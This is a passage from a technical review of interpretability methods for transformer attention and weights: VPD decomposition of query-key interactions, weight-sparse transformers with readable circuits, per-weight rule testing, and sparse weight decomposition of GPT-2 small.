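If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both sums of parts, their product is a sum over pairs of parts. Let $u_c$ and $v_c$ belong to the query parts and $\tilde u_d$ and $\tilde v_d$ to the key parts. Leaving out the remainders, the dot product of query and key in one head is

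$$\sum_{c,d} (v_c \cdot x_i)\;\big(u_c^\top R_{j-i}\, \tilde u_d\big)\;(\tilde v_d \cdot x_j)$$

The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the two parts. The middle factor depends only on the weights and, because the model uses rotary embeddings, on the distance between the tokens. Any change of coordinates for a head's queries and keys that preserves the head's scores also preserves this factor.

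The model has six heads per layer, and VPD decomposes their stacked matrices together, so a single part can write to all six. The read directions are the same for every head, but each head has its own section of $u_c$ and $\tilde u_d$. In layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at 0), VPD found 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use. Each head's score is therefore a sum of 720 terms, one for each pair of a query part and a key part.

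As a made-up example, suppose a query part has an activation of 2 and a key part has an activation of 3 at every earlier token. If the middle factor is 1.5 at distance 1 and −0.2 at distance 10, the pair adds 9 to the dot product with the previous token and subtracts 1.2 from the dot product with the token ten back. The heads here have 128 dimensions, so the score gap is $10.2/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.9$, which gives the previous token about 2.5 times the weight of the more distant one. The pair's contribution depends on distance and not on which words the tokens are. Without rotary embeddings, it would add the same amount to every key's score, which would leave the softmax weights unchanged.

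Bushnaq and colleagues scale the middle factor by the lengths of the read directions, adjust its sign according to the parts' usual activations, and call the result the interaction strength.

### Three attention behaviours

In layer 1, head 1 gives about 60 percent of its weight to the previous token, and several other heads also give it substantial weight. The largest query part, number 316, is causally important on 96.7 percent of tokens, and the largest key part, number 329, on 99.8 percent. In head 1 and in other heads, their interaction is strongest at short distances and weak or negative further back. These two parts work much like the pair in the example.

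To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues removed query parts one at a time and measured the average attention at each distance. Removing part 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there strongly, while removing other parts made no visible difference. They also subtracted only the term for the pair 316–329 from the scores on individual prompts, and attention to recent tokens disappeared. The second test is more specific, because removing part 316 also removes its pairs with all the other key parts. The first test could miss the effects of other query parts, since a part that matters on few tokens would hardly change an average over all of them.

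One behaviour may be spread over several heads because together they could carry more information from the previous token than one head can. In support of this, the heads seem to read largely different subspaces of the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues call this evidence weak, because the overlap between heads was close to what random matrices would give.

Query part 316 also pairs with key part 119, which is important on 16 percent of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks, but also some words such as "the" and "and". This pair interacts most strongly at longer distances, and the range differs between heads. Head 4 can attend to these boundary tokens far back in the text, while head 2 attends to them only weakly and when they are very close. Information about the last boundary could help the model close a bracket or continue a list, but the researchers did not trace how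 later layers use it.

Query part 308 is more selective. It is strongly active on most copula verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remains", but it is usually causally important only when "it", "there" or "here" precedes the verb, so it matters in "there is" but usually not in "she is". This is probably because a query part can affect attention only if a matching key part is active somewhere earlier. Part 308 interacts strongly with two key parts, one active on "it" and the other mainly on "there", but also on "here" and "it". Most of this interaction is in head 3, with a little in head 5. The match is crude, because a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

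| Attention | Query and key parts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To recent tokens | 316 and 329 | interaction strengths; removal of the query part; removal of the pair's term on example prompts |
| To syntax boundaries | 316 and 119 | interaction strengths; example texts; attention maps computed from the pair alone |
| From a copula verb to "it" or "there" | 308 with 218 and 485 | interaction strengths; example texts; learned causal importance |

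Only the first row includes an ablation that tests the behaviour, and it measures the effect on attention, not on the predicted word. The causal importances in the last row are a network's estimates. VPD trains them on ablations, so they are not purely observational, but no experiment removed the copula pairs and measured attention from those verbs.

### How complete the decomposition is

The decomposition uses about 10,000 parts, of which a token needs 205 on average. With every part but no remainders, the model's loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the parts with nonzero importance raises the loss to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12 percent of its training. When the researchers varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, on a slightly stricter count. In comparable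 dictionaries for feed-forward blocks, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

VPD only partly meets its central requirement. After a 20-step search for damaging masks, the masked model's predictions differed from the original's by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2, so masking some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts completely changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition but don't know how much robustness is enough. They don't aim for perfect robustness because an adversary can always add up small amounts of noise from many inactive parts.

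One of their examples shows why removing all the other parts is too easy a test. After "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six parts raises this to 0.895, but if an adversary can switch the others partly back on, it falls below 0.0005. A set of 150 parts, chosen to withstand such attacks, keeps it at 0.443. The six parts include no query or key parts, so every attention score should be zero and the weights uniform. Uniform attention is enough to carry "female" from "princess" to "lost" in a three-word text, but the model does it differently. In the larger set, the information passes through a key part in layer 3 that is active on nearly every token, as part of general attention to the previous token.

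VPD also has no principled measure of how simple a part is, and the researchers studied only a few behaviours of a small model. Their method for grouping parts into larger units looks for parts that matter at the same token, so it can miss a query part and a key part that always work together at different tokens. *Sparse Weight Decomposition*, described below, reports that VPD, applied with its original loss to a single matrix of GPT-2 small, never matched the model's predictions closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits.

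### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually during training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They constrained the activations less, leaving about a quarter nonzero.

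Sparsity also gives the coordinates a meaning they lack in a dense model. Rotating the residual stream, or making most changes of coordinates inside a head, would fill the matrices with nonzero entries, so training has to settle on particular axes. This makes it reasonable to interpret single channels of a query, key or value.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues trained a mask to keep as few neurons and channels as possible while the model still did well on the task. They fixed each removed neuron or channel at its average activation over the training data. They used 20 tasks, each with a choice between two next tokens. At equal loss on ordinary code, the circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense one. Removing a circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance, so the circuits are necessary as well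 as sufficient for their tasks.

The clearest circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one feed-forward neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, in a single channel, and the second neuron's output as its value, also in a single channel.
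3. The last token has a constant positive query in that key channel, so the head attends to the opening mark, copies its type and raises the matching closing mark.

The score here is the product of two numbers, one of which is constant, so the head gives opening marks a fixed advantage, as a query bias would. A heat map would not show that the query token plays no part in the choice. The four neurons and channels in these steps have only 41 connections to the whole network, nine of them in the circuit, so it might be possible to find such a circuit without knowing the task.

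A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head has nearly zero queries and constant keys, so it spreads its attention evenly, and its value channel responds to opening brackets. Its output is the share of opening brackets among the tokens so far, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth. A later head uses that number as its query and compares the resulting scores with a strong attention sink. The scores exceed the sink only when the list is nested, and the model then outputs the double bracket.

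Because the average is even, two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same share as one among 10, so the circuit should treat a long nested list as a flat one. The full sparse model did fail on long nested lists, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it close a flat list twice. These failures support the circuit explanation more strongly than a low loss on the original task does, because the researchers predicted them from the circuit.

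Some circuits are less tidy. To recall whether a variable holds a set or a string, the model copies the variable's name to the token where the variable was defined, and a later head matches that name, much like an induction head. The circuit's queries, keys and values use seven channels with 100 connections, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task. They spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple.

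Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

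### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in other texts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore ask whether a short rule can predict where a weight matters across ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, find the tokens where the predictions change most, and have a language model propose up to 100 rules for that weight, written as small Python functions. One rule is "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

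They test a rule by restoring the removed weight only on tokens where the rule applies, and then only on the other tokens. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.341, the rule recovers 90 percent of the effect. If restoring it only on the other tokens lowers the loss to 2.348, they account for 20 percent. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, so this rule gets 0.8 and passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule may not apply to more than half of all tokens, since a rule that always applied would recover the whole effect.

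| Model | Passes on one new text sample | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 percent for sparse models, which matches none of the columns in the paper's results table. The strict figures in the last column are safer to quote. The two models trained on simple stories make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. Absolute rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. In a looser test, they varied by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

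The low pass rates for dense models are expected, because a single weight in a dense model is one entry in an arbitrary coordinate system and usually has very little effect alone. The result therefore doesn't show that dense models lack simple parts. It also doesn't show how many entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ would pass, since the sampled weights come from feed-forward blocks.

The scores also depend on what form the rules can take. For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule that looked only at the current token scored −0.98. When rules could also look back up to eight tokens, the best score was 0.83. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore regard their rates as a lower bound on what the method could find. They also stress that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes.

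### Does a sparse model compute as a dense one does?

A sparse model may be readable because training forced it to solve tasks differently. Dense models can spread a computation over thousands of small weights, but a sparse model has too few nonzero weights to do this. A readable circuit would then explain the sparse model but not necessarily dense ones. The circuit may also misrepresent how the sparse model itself works, a concern raised in Drori's 2026 post "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful".

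Gao and colleagues offer evidence that sparse and dense models are alike. Both find largely the same tokens hard to predict, but this is weak evidence because models with quite different mechanisms would also struggle with the same unpredictable text. The trick with long nested lists also works on dense models of similar ability, which is stronger evidence because the trick came from studying the sparse circuit. But attention in dense models becomes more diffuse in long texts for several reasons, so the shared failure doesn't establish a shared mechanism.

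The third piece of evidence comes from bridges, which are learned maps between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse model at the same layer. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model and its bridges together, so that switching between the two models at any layer still gave good predictions. They then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar edit meant to make a line of code end in a colon had a weaker effect.

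These edits show that the dense model has a direction for quotation type that affects its output, but not that a dense head finds the opening mark the same way, with one key channel and a constant query. Training with the bridges also pushed the sparse model towards the dense model's representations, so the result is weak evidence about sparse models trained alone. Gao and colleagues call this work preliminary and consider it plausible, but not established, that the same circuit patterns occur in both kinds of model.

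They agree that fixing removed nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness within the sparse model. The princess example makes this problem clearer. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that methods that find circuits with masks but without adversarial removals will tend to leave out parts that matter. The tests with long lists and stray brackets partly address this concern for the bracket circuit, because they were run on the complete model.

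### Sparse factors for an existing model

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for few connections without training a new model. They approximate each matrix of a trained model by a sum of rank-one units,

$$W \approx \sum_i w_i r_i^\top$$

in which most entries of the read vectors $r_i$ and write vectors $w_i$ are zero. The fit minimises the error in the matrix's output on a sample of real activations, within a fixed budget of nonzero entries. VPD wants few parts to matter at each token, whereas this method wants each unit to have few connections.

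For one matrix in GPT-2 small, a few thousand tokens of text were enough for a close fit. With all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices replaced, the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero entries without adding new ones lowered it to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from scratch, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. Both models have about a third as many nonzero weights as the dense matrices, so the comparison is weak evidence about much sparser models, such as those with one nonzero weight in 1,000.

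Yan and colleagues also compared their units with exact singular vectors, which needed many more connections to reproduce the same behaviour. Part of this difference comes from counting connections, because a singular vector normally connects to every coordinate. When they counted units instead, singular vectors sometimes did nearly as well.

Their one attention example expands a score into pairs of query and key units, as VPD does. They screened five pairs per head on three prompts and picked the case with the clearest response. It comes from head 9.3 of GPT-2 small, on the text "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked". The chosen pair lowers the score of "When" and raises those of most later tokens. Removing the pair's query unit made attention shift sharply to "When", with one weight changing by 0.775. The unit apparently keeps the head from using the first token as a sink here. But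 removing the unit affects every pair it belongs to. The test also covers only one selected prompt and doesn't measure the model's answer.

Yan and colleagues warn that their units can vary with the text sample, the starting point and the number of entries allowed. Rotating a dense model's residual stream would also change the sparse units, even though the model's predictions would stay the same. The coordinates in a dense model generally have no clear meaning, so a short list of connections between them is no easier to read than a long one.
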